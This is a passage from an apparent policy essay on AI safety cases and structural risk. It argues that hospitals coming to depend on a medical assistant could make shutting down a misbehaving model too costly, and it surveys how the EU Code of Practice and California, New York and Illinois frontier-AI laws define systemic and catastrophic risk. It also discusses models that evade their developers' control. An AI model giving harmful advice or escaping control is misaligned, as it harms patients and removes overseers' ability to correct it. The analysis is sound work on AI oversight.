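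On the scope reading, the safety case is unfinished. The developer should state that it has not assessed dependence, and say who will and by when. A later edition could report a trial in which hospitals worked for a week without the assistant. If the trial went well, the developer could draw a broader conclusion.

On the dismissal reading, the developer does not expect to fill the gap itself. It should say that it regards dependence as a matter for the health authorities, and explain why. Any overall claim of safety would rest on the assumption that the authorities make hospitals keep enough trained staff. A safety case can include assumptions about what other people do, but the developer needs evidence for them. If no authority requires hospitals to keep enough trained staff, the developer can't claim overall safety. It also can't treat the remaining risk as small because someone else is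 responsible for it.

A company might object that no safety document can list everything it leaves out, and that crash-test reports don't mention traffic jams. The objection is fair if the company claims only what its tests cover. A developer that titled its document a misuse and misalignment safety case would have much less to add about what it left out than one that called its assistant safe.

Dependence can weaken even the narrower document's argument about misalignment. One type of safety case that Shah and colleagues describe rests on the claim that the developer would notice harmful output and "take corrective action that prevents the harm". The most obvious corrective action is to switch the model off.

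Suppose each hospital sees 100 patients a day, or 60,000 in total, and the monitor detects that the assistant has begun giving harmful advice to 1 patient in 1,000, or 60 a day. In the first month after release, the hospitals still have trained nurses, who make a harmful error with 1 patient in 2,000, or 30 a day. Switching the assistant off would halve the number of patients harmed, so the developer does it.

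Three years later, untrained staff at 400 hospitals would make a harmful error with 1 patient in 50, or 800 a day. The other 200 hospitals would add 10. Switching the assistant off would then mean 810 people harmed each day instead of 60, so the developer would do better to leave the faulty model running while repairing it. The developer might be able to go back to an earlier version, but only if that version didn't have the same fault.

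The assistant would still pass every test in the original safety case, but the developer could no longer take the actions that the safety case relied on. A developer therefore has to examine dependence to keep its misalignment argument up to date, even if it thinks dependence is a political problem.

### The European Code of Practice

Lawmakers could make the choice between the readings matter less by requiring developers to address structural risk whatever they think of it. The European Union has partly done this. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (10 July 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply to these providers whether or not they sign.

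Signatories to the Code must list risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. They must always include four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

None of the four is a structural risk as such, but the signatories' own lists could include some. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code, reports that the types of risk signatories must consider include public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being, with harm to democratic processes as one example. Signatories also agree to consider "current adoption rates" when they look for risks. This matters because structural harm often depends more on how many people use a model than on what the model can do.

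The maker of the hospital assistant would therefore have to consider dependence. If it decided that the risk was systemic, it would have to write scenarios, estimate the risk and judge whether it was acceptable before releasing the model. If it was not, the company would have to add safeguards and assess the risk again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must repeat this until every risk they have identified is acceptable.

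But the developer first decides which risks to identify, and it has a good argument for leaving dependence out. The experts who led the drafting explain, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, that the core of the legal definition is a risk specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. Hospitals could come to depend on a cheap, fairly ordinary model, so a developer could say that the danger comes from how hospitals behave, not from anything new its model can do.

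Regulators could reply that the Code tells signatories to settle doubtful cases in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. The outcome would depend on how firmly the EU's AI Office pressed the point.

The process for identifying risks has no exemption for problems that engineers can't solve, so a signatory could not leave a risk off its list just by calling it non-technical. But once a developer identifies a risk, it must reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A developer that doubts it can do this for a structural risk has a reason not to identify it.

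### Three American state laws

The American states that regulate the most advanced models have set a much narrower scope. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

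Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". The official texts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bear this out. All three laws define it as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

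- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

This definition leaves out nearly all structural harm. A slow loss of human influence is not a single incident, and it is neither a physical injury nor a loss of property. Even a sudden structural disaster would usually fall outside the definition. Suppose the hospital assistant broke down one night and 60 patients died because nobody could do its job. That would be a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but the model would not have helped to make a weapon, done something that would be a crime if a person did it, or escaped anyone's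 control.

A crash caused by AI trading agents would probably not count either, unless the agents did something like commit fraud. New York's act also states that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. All three laws exclude lawful federal government activity, which rules out much of what a government might do in an arms race.

An incident that the laws cover can still have structural causes. If competition pushed a developer to skip safety checks and its model then escaped control, the escape could count, but the laws would treat it the same whether or not competition was to blame. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized a similar approach, in which analysts looked only at the last link in the causal chain.

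SB 53's narrow definition is poor evidence that structural risks are not technical problems. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Legislators may have chosen a definition that could pass and that companies could apply, whatever they thought about other risks.

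The definition also affects what developers may say in public. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that called its assistant safe for society without mentioning dependence would probably not break that rule, since dependence is not legally a catastrophic risk. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, might still apply, and New York's act expressly leaves other legal duties in place. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, but they will check compliance with the same rules, so they would have no reason to ask about dependence.

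The definition of catastrophic risk could change. California's technology department must review some of the state law's definitions every year from 2027, but not this one. The agencies that administer the New York and Illinois laws will be able to recommend amendments in their yearly reports, which start in 2028 and 2029.

For now, a developer that holds the dismissal view cannot cite these laws as proof that governments have taken over the problem. One that holds the scope view could go beyond the laws by adding structural risk to the safety policy it has to publish. But large developers must follow their published policies, and New York can fine violators up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court might decide that this rule covers only the parts of a policy about catastrophic risk. Until one does, a company's lawyers may prefer to put any promise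 about structural risk in a research paper, because the company can't be fined for breaking a promise made there.
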